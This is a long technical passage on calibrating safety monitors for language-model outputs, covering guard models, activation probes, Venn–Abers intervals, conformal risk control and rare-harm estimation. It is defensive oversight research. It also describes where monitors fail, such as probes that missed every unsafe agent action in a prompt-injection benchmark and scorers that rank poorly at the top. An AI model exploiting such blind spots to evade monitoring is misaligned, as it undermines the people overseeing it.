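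Exchangeability supports one side of this test. In the worked example, the string stretched over the running count of positives never falls below the count, so the fitted values above any fixed score add up to at least the number of positives there. The upper values above that score therefore add up to at least the number of dangerous outputs, on average over calibration sets and new outputs. The lower values have no matching guarantee for part of the ranking. They can add up to more than the number of dangerous outputs if the cut-off falls inside a block and the scorer ranks badly there.

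The team should also report the width of the intervals among the top scores. In the five-positive example, the average width is 30 percentage points over the first ten gaps but about 1 point over the whole ranking, so an average over all traffic would make this monitor look very precise.

This test adds little work to monitoring, because reviewers already read the highest-scoring outputs and only need to record what they find. It also finds positives quickly. The top 20 compounds in screen 827 included 12 positives, while 20 random compounds would usually have included none. But the test gives no information about positives that score low. Toccaceli and colleagues found that the scores of active compounds in that screen formed two separate clusters. If the lower cluster overlaps the scores of inactive compounds, accurate probabilities for the highest-scoring compounds are not evidence that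 the scorer can identify the other active ones.

The methods in these studies carry over to monitoring more easily than the results. The computation is fast enough for monitoring. Processing the 28,000 calibration compounds and 10,000 test compounds took under five seconds on one processor core, not counting the scoring. But the benchmark classifiers used tabular data, and Manokhin says that text needs separate study. All of these studies also drew their test cases from the same collection as the calibration set, whereas a monitor scores outputs that arrive later.

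The lower base rate alone would make a much smaller share of flags correct. In screen 3717, the scorer found 81.7% of the active compounds, and 93.7% of the compounds it picked were active. If the scorer had the same recall and false positive rate in a stream where 1 output in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 13% of the outputs it flagged would be dangerous.

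## Guard models that score a language model's outputs

A monitor for a language model often gets its scores from a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a prompt or a reply is safe. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known examples. A guard model reads the conversation and instructions that define unsafe content, then answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe".

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain how to get a number from this answer. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a raw value, or logit, for every word it could produce. If z_u is the logit for "unsafe" and z_s the logit for "safe", the score is

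exp(z_u) / (exp(z_u) + exp(z_s)).

This score measures only how strongly the guard model favours one word over the other. Although it lies between 0 and 1 like a probability, the formula doesn't ensure that 90 out of 100 outputs with a score of 0.9 are unsafe.

An activation probe is a much smaller classifier than a guard model. It reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally while processing text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

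### Calibration of existing guard models

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 public benchmarks and found all of them badly calibrated. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 11.4%. The error varied greatly between benchmarks. The original Llama Guard's error was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on the prompts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Most of the models were overconfident, with the majority of their predictions between 90% and 100%. Some benchmarks contain almost only harmful prompts, so the figures don't predict the error in ordinary traffic.

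The error also depended on which model wrote the reply. WildGuard's error on replies to jailbreak prompts was 9.2% when Qwen wrote them and 37.3% when Koala did. A team should therefore calibrate on labeled replies from the model it monitors.

Another test suggests that a guard model's score for a reply depends partly on the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced the replies with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave this blank reply a 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts but only 16.4% after unsafe ones. A monitor built on this score would probably rank some polite refusals of dangerous requests as more dangerous than they are.

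Liu and colleagues tried three corrections. Temperature scaling divides both logits by a constant. Contextual calibration divides the two probabilities by those the guard model gives to an empty input, and batch calibration divides the probabilities by their averages over a batch of inputs. Temperature scaling reduced the error on replies for most guard models but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration reduced Llama Guard's error on prompts from 28.5% to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

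When the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe", none of these corrections changes the order of the scores. Venn–Abers prediction uses only that order, so it would give the same pair of probabilities with or without them. A guard model's overconfidence therefore doesn't affect a Venn–Abers layer, but ranking outputs badly does.

### Activation probes and the unit of an alarm

Good average ranking may not be enough either. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes on a small AI agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent's tools return. The probes read the agent's activations just after it received such data and predicted whether it would carry out the hidden instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times.

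One probe had an AUC of 0.922, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted unsafely. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao treats the test as inconclusive because the plan required at least 40 unsafe cases.

AUC can be this high because it averages over all pairs of dangerous and harmless outputs, while a strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless ones. Suppose 8% of harmless outputs score above every dangerous one and the rest score below. The AUC is then 0.92, but any threshold with 5% false alarms misses every dangerous output. With five dangerous outputs and 995 harmless ones, isotonic regression would pool the five with the roughly 80 harmless outputs above them and give the whole block a probability of about 6%. The team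 would at least see that a high-scoring output is still probably harmless.

Gao also shows why a team must decide what counts as one case before it labels anything. An agent may take many steps in a task, and a monitor may score each step. If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a harmless task with ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A team that reviews whole tasks should therefore label whole tasks and give each one a single score, such as the highest score of any step. Venn–Abers prediction then requires the tasks to be exchangeable, but not the steps within a task, which usually resemble each other.

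Gao's method for setting thresholds also needs a minimum number of labelled negatives. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most α, a team needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α) independent negatives. That is 59 negatives for a rate of 5%, and about 33,000 for a rate of 0.009%, which the monitor in the first example would need to reach 50% precision.

### ProbGuard

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a guard model to output a probability directly. ProbGuard estimates, from the first few tokens of a reply, how likely the full reply is to be unsafe. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Huang and colleagues built its training data as follows:

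1. Give a language model a harmful prompt and stop it after 5 to 15 tokens.
2. Let the model continue from that point 16 separate times.
3. Have a second model, a trained judge called CalibEval, label each of the 16 replies as safe or unsafe.
4. Use the share of unsafe replies as the target probability.

ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the prompt and the probabilities the model assigned to its 50 most likely tokens at each step. It doesn't need the model's activations, so one trained ProbGuard can monitor several models.

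Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the target. For the model Qwen3-8B on prompts from the PKU safety dataset, ProbGuard scored 0.0141 and the best alternative, Qwen3Guard-stream, scored 0.1151. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Huang and colleagues write in the abstract that it was also the best calibrated in all nine, but ShieldHead had a slightly lower expected calibration error in one (0.0942, compared with 0.0989 for ProbGuard).

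The target here is a share of 16 replies instead of a single outcome, so these Brier scores are not comparable with ordinary ones. If the true risk is 50%, a perfect prediction gets a Brier score of 0.25 against single outcomes but about 0.016 against shares of 16. The comparison also favours ProbGuard, since Huang and colleagues trained it to predict this quantity, with the same judge and prompts from the same three datasets. Most of the other methods were built to classify text as safe or unsafe.

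The results are weak evidence about rare events in ordinary traffic, because all of the training prompts were harmful and 16 continuations are too few to measure a small risk. If 1% of continuations are unsafe, all 16 will be safe about 85% of the time. ProbGuard's probabilities also match the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. ProbGuard gives one number per output, with no guarantee and no indication of how uncertain the number is.

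### Adding a Venn–Abers layer

A team can add a Venn–Abers layer to any of these scores, including ProbGuard's, without changing the guard model. The team labels a calibration set from its own traffic and looks up each new score in the table of pairs described earlier. The layer replaces the guard model's probability estimate with the shares of outputs that the team's reviewers found dangerous.

A literature search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that applied Venn–Abers prediction to a monitor for a language model. The closest precedent is the 2022 study of language-understanding models mentioned earlier. The Venn–Abers layer is therefore a proposal supported by a general theorem and results in other fields.

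One practical problem is that many outputs may have the same score. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to score emails for phishing and got only 10 or 11 different values. The scores were so coarse that isotonic regression led to the same decisions as a threshold on the raw scores. Suppose 40 of the monitoring team's 1,000 calibration outputs share the top score and include all five positives. A new output with that score would get the pair 5/41 and 6/41, or 12.2% and 14.6%. The interval is narrow, but the score doesn't distinguish between the 40 outputs. If the team has access to the logits, it can avoid most ties by using the unrounded z_u − z_s as the score.

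### Gathering the calibration set

Labels are easiest to collect for outputs that the monitor has already flagged, because reviewers read these anyway. If the team flags every output above a fixed score and labels all of them, these outputs are exchangeable with future flagged outputs. The guarantee then holds for flagged outputs but not for the rest of the traffic.

In the example with five positives, suppose the team had labelled only the top 50 outputs. Any output that scored below them would get an interval from 0 to 2/41, or 4.9%. With all 1,000 labels, the upper value just below rank 500 is 0.22%. The theorem doesn't cover the part of the traffic below the top 50, because no labelled output came from it, so the wider interval can't be treated as a cautious version of the narrower one.

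Labels mislead even more when something other than the score decides which outputs get them. Suppose 2% of outputs with a certain score are dangerous, and reviewers label only those that a second filter also flags. If that filter catches 80% of the dangerous outputs and 5% of the harmless ones, about 25% of the labelled outputs with this score will be dangerous, so the monitor will overstate the probability of danger about twelvefold. Using user reports or reviewers' hunches to choose which outputs to label can distort a calibration set in the same way.

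A random audit of all outputs avoids this problem and can find dangerous outputs that the monitor ranked low, but it requires labeling a great many outputs to find a few dangerous ones.

A compromise is to label high-scoring outputs more often, with known probabilities. Suppose a team labels every output above a fixed cut-off and a random 1% of the others. Each label then gets a weight equal to one divided by its probability of being chosen:

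| | Outputs in a month | Labelled | Weight of each label | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Below the cut-off | 99,000 | 990 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The weighted estimate is 120 dangerous outputs, or 0.12% of the traffic. Without the weights, the team would get 21 out of 1,990, or 1.06%. A random sample of 1,990 outputs would have contained only two or three positives on average, so the team found many more for the same effort. But the single positive below the cut-off contributes 100 of the estimated 120, so the estimate would have been 20 if the audit had missed it.

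The Venn–Abers guarantee still holds under this kind of weighting if the team also weights the isotonic regression. The original proof assumes that every output in the collection is equally likely to be the new one. Here an output below the cut-off is 100 times as likely to be the new one as an output above it, because the team labelled only 1% of the outputs below the cut-off. If every output, including the new one, counts in proportion to its weight, the weighted share of positives in a block is again the probability that the new output is dangerous. This argument requires independent draws and exact sampling probabilities, and every output must have some chance of being labelled. Labelling only flagged outputs violates the last condition.

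The guarantee still holds, but the intervals are wider. A new output below the cut-off counts 100 times, so its trial label has a large effect. Suppose it scores just below the cut-off and the audited positive scores much lower. A trial label of 1 adds 100 to the positives in the new output's block, and that block can include at most the 1,000 outputs above it. Its upper value is therefore about 10%, although such outputs may be dangerous far less often. The team could instead fit separate predictors above and below the cut-off, each with the ordinary guarantee, but an output that scored higher than all the audited ones in its group would then have an upper value of 1.

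### Errors in the labels

The guarantee applies to reviewers' labels, whether or not they are correct. When positives are rare, even a small rate of false alarms among reviewers can produce more false positives than true ones. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of the 995 harmless outputs in the five-positive example as dangerous, they add about ten false positives. The calibration set then has about 15 positives, two thirds of them false.

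Most of these errors fall in the bulk of the traffic, which should contain hardly any positives. The 950 outputs below rank 50 would contain nine or ten false positives, and their probabilities would be around 1% instead of between 0 and 0.2%. With the costs used earlier, review is worthwhile above 0.5%, so the team would review nearly everything.

Missed positives do less damage to the calibration set. If reviewers overlook 10% of dangerous outputs, the team loses half a positive on average.

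Automated judges can make the problem much worse. Measured against the PKU dataset's labels, ProbGuard's judge caught 94.4% of unsafe replies but wrongly marked 5.8% of safe ones as unsafe. At these rates, it would mark about 62 of the 1,000 outputs as dangerous, and more than nine in ten of those would be harmless. The results also depend heavily on the definition of "unsafe". On the same data, GPT-5's judgments differed from the dataset's labels for 41.4% of the safe replies.

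A team can correct the overall rate if it knows how often its labellers are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose such a correction for model judges, with confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the test data and a smaller set of human labels. If labellers catch a share r of positives and wrongly mark a share f of negatives, the observed rate is rb + f(1 − b), where b is the true base rate. Solving for b gives

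b = (observed rate − f) / (r − f).

With r = 1, f = 1% and an observed rate of 1.495%, the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.5%. But if the team believes f is 1.2%, the formula gives 0.3%. Measuring f to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 outputs known to be harmless. The formula also corrects only the total. It doesn't show which of the 15 positives are wrong, so it can't correct the Venn–Abers pairs.

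Having a second reviewer check every output marked as dangerous takes less work, since only 15 outputs need rereading here. If the second reviewer also has a 1% false alarm rate and makes errors independently, about 0.1 false positives would remain. In practice, more would probably remain, because a borderline output is likely to mislead both reviewers. The final labels are still exchangeable as long as the team follows the same procedure for every output.

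### Acting on an interval

As before, the team compares both values with the probability at which review starts to pay. If a review costs 1 unit and a missed dangerous output costs 20, that probability is 1/20, or 0.05. Three of the intervals in the five-positive example lead to different decisions:

| Position of the new output | Interval | Decision at a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Just below rank 500 | 0 to 0.0022 | Pass |
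| Just below rank 20 | 0.024 to 0.091 | Undecided |
| Just below rank 4 | 0.143 to 0.75 | Review |

At this threshold, about 1% of outputs clearly need review, about 2% are undecided (from just below rank 10 to just below rank 28), and the remaining 97% can pass. Reviewing all the undecided outputs as well would nearly triple the number of reviews, from about 10 to 29 per 1,000 outputs.

For an undecided output, the team can compare the worst cases. If the true probability is 0.024, a review wastes 1 − 20 × 0.024, or about 0.5 units. If it is 0.091, passing the output loses 20 × 0.091 − 1, or about 0.8 units. A cautious team would choose review because its worst-case loss is smaller. Under this rule, the team reviews an output whenever the midpoint of its interval is above the threshold. This is only a rule of thumb, since the interval may not contain the true probability.

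Methods that give a single probability lead to different decisions about this output. The team would pass the output if it used the plain isotonic value of 0.025, but would review it if it used the merged log-loss value of 0.085.

A team with a more expensive monitor could also run it only on the undecided outputs. More labels in this range would help most with future decisions, so the team might audit these outputs more heavily, provided that it records the sampling probabilities and uses the weights.

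### CORA and other thresholds with a risk limit

The nearest tested alternative sets a threshold that guarantees a limit on average harm, instead of estimating a probability for each output. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that operate a phone. Before the agent taps, types or swipes, a model called the Guardian scores the risk of that action, given the user's goal and what is on the screen. The system carries out actions that score at or below the threshold and sends the rest to a second model, which recommends stopping, asking the user or having the agent reconsider.

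CORA sets the threshold by conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction. The team chooses a limit α, such as 5%, and labels n actions as harmful or harmless. The threshold is the highest one for which

(harmful actions at or below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the labelled actions and the new one are exchangeable, the probability that the new action is harmful and the system carries it out is at most α. This limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues describe it, not quite accurately, as a limit on the share of the agent's autonomous actions that are harmful. If the system carried out only 10% of the proposed actions, half of the executed actions could be harmful without breaking a 5% limit.

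With a 5% limit on the harm rate, CORA carried out 89.95% of 1,075 labelled actions, and 2.42% of the 1,075 were both harmful and carried out. The paper calls these actions a calibration pool in one place and a holdout set in another, so it is unclear whether the test was independent. In a separate experiment in the appendix, the harm rate at the same threshold was 5.67%, which is over the limit.

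Feng and colleagues also tested CORA on 150 harmful, human-written tasks from a new benchmark, Phone-Harm. The harm rate was 4.37% of all steps with CORA and 3.58% for the same agent without it. The paper reports "goal achievement" of 79.80% with CORA and 44.44% without it, but the appendix defines this as the share of steps carried out, so it doesn't measure whether the agent achieved its goals. Of the steps carried out, 5.34% were harmful with CORA and 6.42% without it. The guarantee doesn't apply to these tasks because they came from a different source than the calibration data. Feng and colleagues propose weighting the calibration data to correct for such differences, but they don't claim that estimated weights fully restore the guarantee.

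A limit of this kind has little effect when harm is rare. In the example with five positives among 1,000 outputs, the formula gives at most 6/1,001, or 0.6%, even if the monitor lets everything through, so a limit of 5% or 1% would never block anything. With a limit of 0.1%, the monitor would pass only outputs that score below the positive at rank 50, and with a limit of 0.05% it couldn't pass any.

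In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by limiting the false alarm rate among safe conversations, which doesn't depend on how common unsafe conversations are. They applied conformal risk control to Llama Guard's scores after each turn. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit, but the monitor always caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. On a different dataset, with a scorer trained for the task, it caught nearly all of them.

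A guaranteed limit can also cause many unnecessary interventions when the scores are weak. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applied conformal risk control to the tool calls of AI agents. Violations stayed at or below 0.06%, but with scores that a real system could compute, the rate of unnecessary intervention was 77% to 84%. The side effects can be much smaller with a better scorer. In phishing tests by Bista and colleagues, a conformal threshold for Claude's scores cut the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

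Schirmer and colleagues also use the method to limit missed detections, but this requires labelled positives. With k labelled positives, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(k + 1). This is about 17% for the team with five positives, and a team with none can't get a useful limit.

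## A model for which no dangerous output has been observed

A team may have no positives when it starts to monitor a new model. Suppose it labels 10,000 randomly drawn outputs and finds that all are harmless.

### Venn–Abers intervals without positives

Rank a new output together with the 10,000 labelled ones, and let it be r-th from the top, counting itself.

- With trial label 0, there are no positives, so every fitted value is 0 and p0 = 0.
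- With trial label 1, the new output is the only positive. It merges with the r − 1 negatives above it, so p1 = 1/r.

The most suspicious output therefore gets an interval from 0 to 100%, the tenth most suspicious gets 0 to 10%, and the least suspicious gets 0 to about 0.01%. More harmless labels wouldn't narrow the first interval, since even an output that scores higher than a million harmless ones gets 0 to 100%.

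The intervals depend only on rank, so a scorer that assigned random scores would produce the same intervals. Without positives, the labels contain no evidence that dangerous outputs score high. The small upper values in the middle of the ranking are therefore no reason to trust the scorer.

The guarantee still holds, but only on average over calibration sets. With this calibration set, the selected value is 0 for every harmless output and 1/r for every dangerous one. All outputs with a selected value of 1/r are therefore dangerous, whereas calibration would require only one in r to be. Other calibration sets the team might have drawn, which contain dangerous outputs, would offset this difference in the average.

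With the earlier break-even point of 0.5%, no output clearly deserves review, because the lower value is always 0. Outputs in the top 199 places, about 2% of the traffic, are undecided. Merging each pair into one number would be misleading. The log-loss formula gives 1/(r + 1), and these values add up to about 8.8 expected dangerous outputs over the 10,001 gaps, even though the sample contained none.

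### An upper limit on the base rate

The same labels say much more about the stream as a whole. If the base rate is b, a random sample of n outputs contains no positives with probability (1 − b)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 outputs, the one-sided limit is 0.03% (the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval used earlier would end at 0.037%). *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to policies trained by reinforcement learning, where 45 clean test episodes are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs.

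The limit of 0.03% on the base rate is consistent with an interval from 0 to 1 for the top output. Only about 1 output in 10,000 scores that high, so all such outputs could be dangerous without pushing the base rate above the limit. A base rate of 0.03% would also mean 300 dangerous outputs in the next million, and the limit can't be used to identify them.

A team can get a more useful limit by sampling from a range of scores that it fixes in advance. If it labels 598 random outputs with scores above a cut-off and all are harmless, the 95% upper limit for the share of dangerous outputs in that range is 0.5%, the break-even point. The limit still describes a group of outputs, but it has a confidence level, which the Venn–Abers upper value lacks.

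Before release, there is no deployment traffic to sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI approximate it by having the new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. They set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about 10%.

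A team that has already seen some failures may still worry about kinds it hasn't seen. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next output shows a new kind of failure. The estimate is the share of outputs so far that are the only example of their kind. In the sample with ten categories of harm, six harms had one example each among 10,000 outputs, so the estimate is 0.06%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, construct an upper limit on this probability that remains valid however often the team checks it, so the team can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit. On records of real coding agents, their limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checks.

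### Adding up the harmful continuations of one prompt

Random sampling gives a lower limit of zero on the probability of a dangerous output until it finds one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026) get a lower limit above zero by searching for harmful replies to a single prompt.

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, so its possible replies form a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch is a possible next token, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that a reply begins that way. The search works as follows:

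1. Pick the partial reply that looks most likely to lead to harm and is not too improbable.
2. Extend it by each of the model's most probable next tokens.
3. If an extended reply is already harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out, using half of it to complete the most promising partial replies.

The total probability of the recorded openings can't exceed the true probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues define harm so that a reply that has become harmful stays harmful, so every reply that begins with a recorded opening counts as harmful. Because the search stops at each opening it records, no reply can begin with two of them and be counted twice. The unexplored branches can only add to the probability. If the search finds three openings with probabilities of 10, 4 and 1 in 10 million, the model's probability of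 a harmful reply is at least 15 in 10 million.

Nazeri and colleagues decide which partial replies look promising by comparing the model's activations with those for 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples, which they sampled from an unrestricted model. If the examples are poor, the search finds less harm and the limit is lower but still valid.

They report results for Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per run. When Llama was asked for the ingredients of a bomb, the lower limit ranged from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies. At the setting with the highest lower limit, the 95% interval from ordinary sampling ran from 0 to 4.9%, so its upper limit was about 80,000 times that lower limit. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower limit was at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

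These tests used a crude definition of harm. For both requests, a reply counted as harmful if it mentioned any of three chemicals, even if it was a refusal. The lower limit also applies to only one prompt. If 1 prompt in a million were this request to Llama, the result would show only that the base rate is at least 6 × 10⁻¹³. A lower limit can show that a model is unsafe, but it can't show that a model is safe.

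### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk from many prompts by testing a few. For each test prompt they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if no sampled reply has shown the behaviour, because the model assigns a probability to every possible reply.

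Their forecast rests on an assumption about the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that for high scores

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + c,

with a and c constant. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The motivation comes from extreme value theory, in which the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. The straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel shape.

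Under this assumption, the exponent of the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent shrinks by a quarter. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 0.003%, for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 0.04% for the riskiest in 100,000.

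Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

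In most of these tests, the behaviour was a single fixed sentence, because its probability takes little computation. Both sets of prompts came from the same source, so the forecasts don't allow for users who change their requests after release. The largest test extrapolated to about a thousand times as many prompts, and a forecast for billions of prompts would go much further.

### Cheaper estimates of rare probabilities

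In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied the narrower problem of how often a random prompt makes a model choose one particular token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, return to this problem with small models of one, two and four layers and probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They find that methods that search for triggering prompts often find none and return an estimate of zero. Their method breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, nine steps with a probability of 10% each give one in a billion. This method was usually more accurate than the best older method when errors in both directions counted about equally. The older method, which tended to overestimate, could do better when underestimates counted for much more, as they might for a safety team.

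*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole reply is harmful. The method alters a model's activations to make it more willing to cause harm, samples replies from this altered version, and weights each harmful reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 100 of 500 sampled replies are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

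A few harmless replies to a request are weak evidence that a model will not give a harmful one. When Llama 3.1 8B always output its most probable token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A limit for one prompt, such as the limit from the tree search, may therefore be a poor guide even to paraphrases of that prompt.

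In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample without the altered model. They pause generation at intervals, copy partial replies that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. They adjust the replies' weights so that the estimate is correct on average, even if they choose the wrong replies to copy. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also adapt methods from statistical physics to this problem.

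An estimate that is correct on average provides a weaker guarantee than a limit. The estimate from a single run can be far too low if the run misses a kind of harm that the real model produces, or too high by chance. These estimates also depend on the judge that marks replies as harmful, and its false alarms can outnumber its true positives, as with the labelling errors described earlier.

### Made-up positives

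A team that has observed no dangerous outputs can ask experts to write some, or generate them with a model whose safeguards it has removed. Adding these examples to the scorer's training set does not invalidate the Venn–Abers guarantee, which holds for any scorer. But if the examples are unrealistic, the scorer may rank real dangerous outputs badly.

In the calibration set they break exchangeability, because a new output from the stream could never have been one of them. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 real outputs share the highest score, and every made-up positive gets that score too. A new output with the same score then gets one of these pairs:

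| Made-up positives added | p0 | p1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/51 = 2.0% |
| 10 | 10/61 = 16.4% | 11/61 = 18.0% |
| 100 | 100/151 = 66.2% | 101/151 = 66.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000/1,051 = 95.1% | 1,001/1,051 = 95.2% |

All 50 real outputs with this score were harmless, but the result depends almost entirely on how many examples the team made up. The intervals are also narrow, which makes the wrong result look precise.

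Made-up cases also tend to look different from real traffic. Williams and colleagues asked a model to distinguish records of standard safety and capability tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the test records as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Cases that are this easy to tell apart aren't exchangeable. A scorer trained on made-up positives could learn to recognise their style instead of the danger.

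Weighting might repair the calibration set in one case. If the team draws prompts at random from real traffic and generates replies with an altered version of the monitored model, it can compute the ratio of probabilities that Angell and colleagues use. If the team uses these ratios as weights, the argument for the weighted audit in the previous section should also apply here, provided that the altered model could produce every reply the real one could. The team would have to weight the new output in the same way. None of these papers tests the idea. The weights are not known for text written by people, or by an unrelated model in response to invented prompts.

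Made-up positives are still useful for testing a monitor. If the monitor misses most of them, it will probably miss real dangers too, though catching them is only weak evidence that it will catch real ones. The team can also set a threshold that catches, say, 95% of the made-up positives and measure its false alarm rate on the 10,000 real outputs. That rate is trustworthy, but the threshold may not catch 95% of real dangers.

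### Bayesian priors

Bayesian methods make up for missing positives with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believed before it saw the labels. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change such beliefs. If 520 test prompts produce no harm, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 0.77 times their previous value. For the team's 10,000 clean outputs, the odds that the base rate is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 20,000 fall to 0.61 times their previous value. A team that had considered the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 38%.

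For a base rate, the usual choice is a beta prior, which has the same effect as adding imaginary labels. With u imaginary positives and v imaginary negatives, and k real positives among n outputs, the estimated base rate is

(u + k) / (u + v + n).

The table compares four priors for 10,000 real labels. The third uses an earlier model's record of one positive in 10,000 as if it applied to the new model. The fourth represents great confidence that one output in a million is dangerous.

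| Imaginary positives and negatives | Estimate, 0 real positives | 95% upper limit, 0 real positives | Estimate, 1 real positive | Estimate, 5 real positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (uniform) | 0.010% | 0.030% | 0.020% | 0.060% |
| 1/2 and 1/2 (Jeffreys) | 0.005% | 0.019% | 0.015% | 0.055% |
| 1 and 9,999 | 0.005% | 0.015% | 0.010% | 0.030% |
| 1 and 999,999 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0002% | 0.0006% |

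The uniform prior reproduces the 3/n limit. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys formula, (k + 1/2)/(n + 1), so that categories with no observed cases don't get a rate of zero.

With no real positives, the numerator consists entirely of imaginary ones, so the uniform estimate is twice the Jeffreys estimate. After five real positives, the two differ by only 9%. The imaginary negatives affect the estimate for much longer. Under the fourth prior, the estimate is still 0.0006% after five positives in 10,000 outputs, an observed share of 0.05%.

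A prior can also give a single probability for a new output, which Venn–Abers prediction can't do here. Suppose 80% of the team's made-up positives score above a cut-off, but only 10 of the 10,000 real outputs do. If real positives score like the made-up ones, a score above the cut-off multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.001, or 800. Such an output then has a 3.8% probability of being dangerous under the Jeffreys prior and 0.08% under the fourth prior. With a break-even point of 0.5%, a team using the Jeffreys prior would review the output and a team using the fourth prior would let it pass. Even after five real positives, the probability under the fourth prior would be only 0.47%. Before any positives, the Venn–Abers interval for the same output starts at 0 and ends between 9% and 100%, depending on the output's exact rank.

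The Bayesian number is calibrated only if the prior is right and the made-up positives are realistic, and we can't check either from the clean labels. An earlier model's record is a reasonable source for a prior. In the study by Williams and colleagues, using the previous model's rates of misbehavior to predict GPT-5.4's worked about as well overall as simulating GPT-5.4's deployment. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

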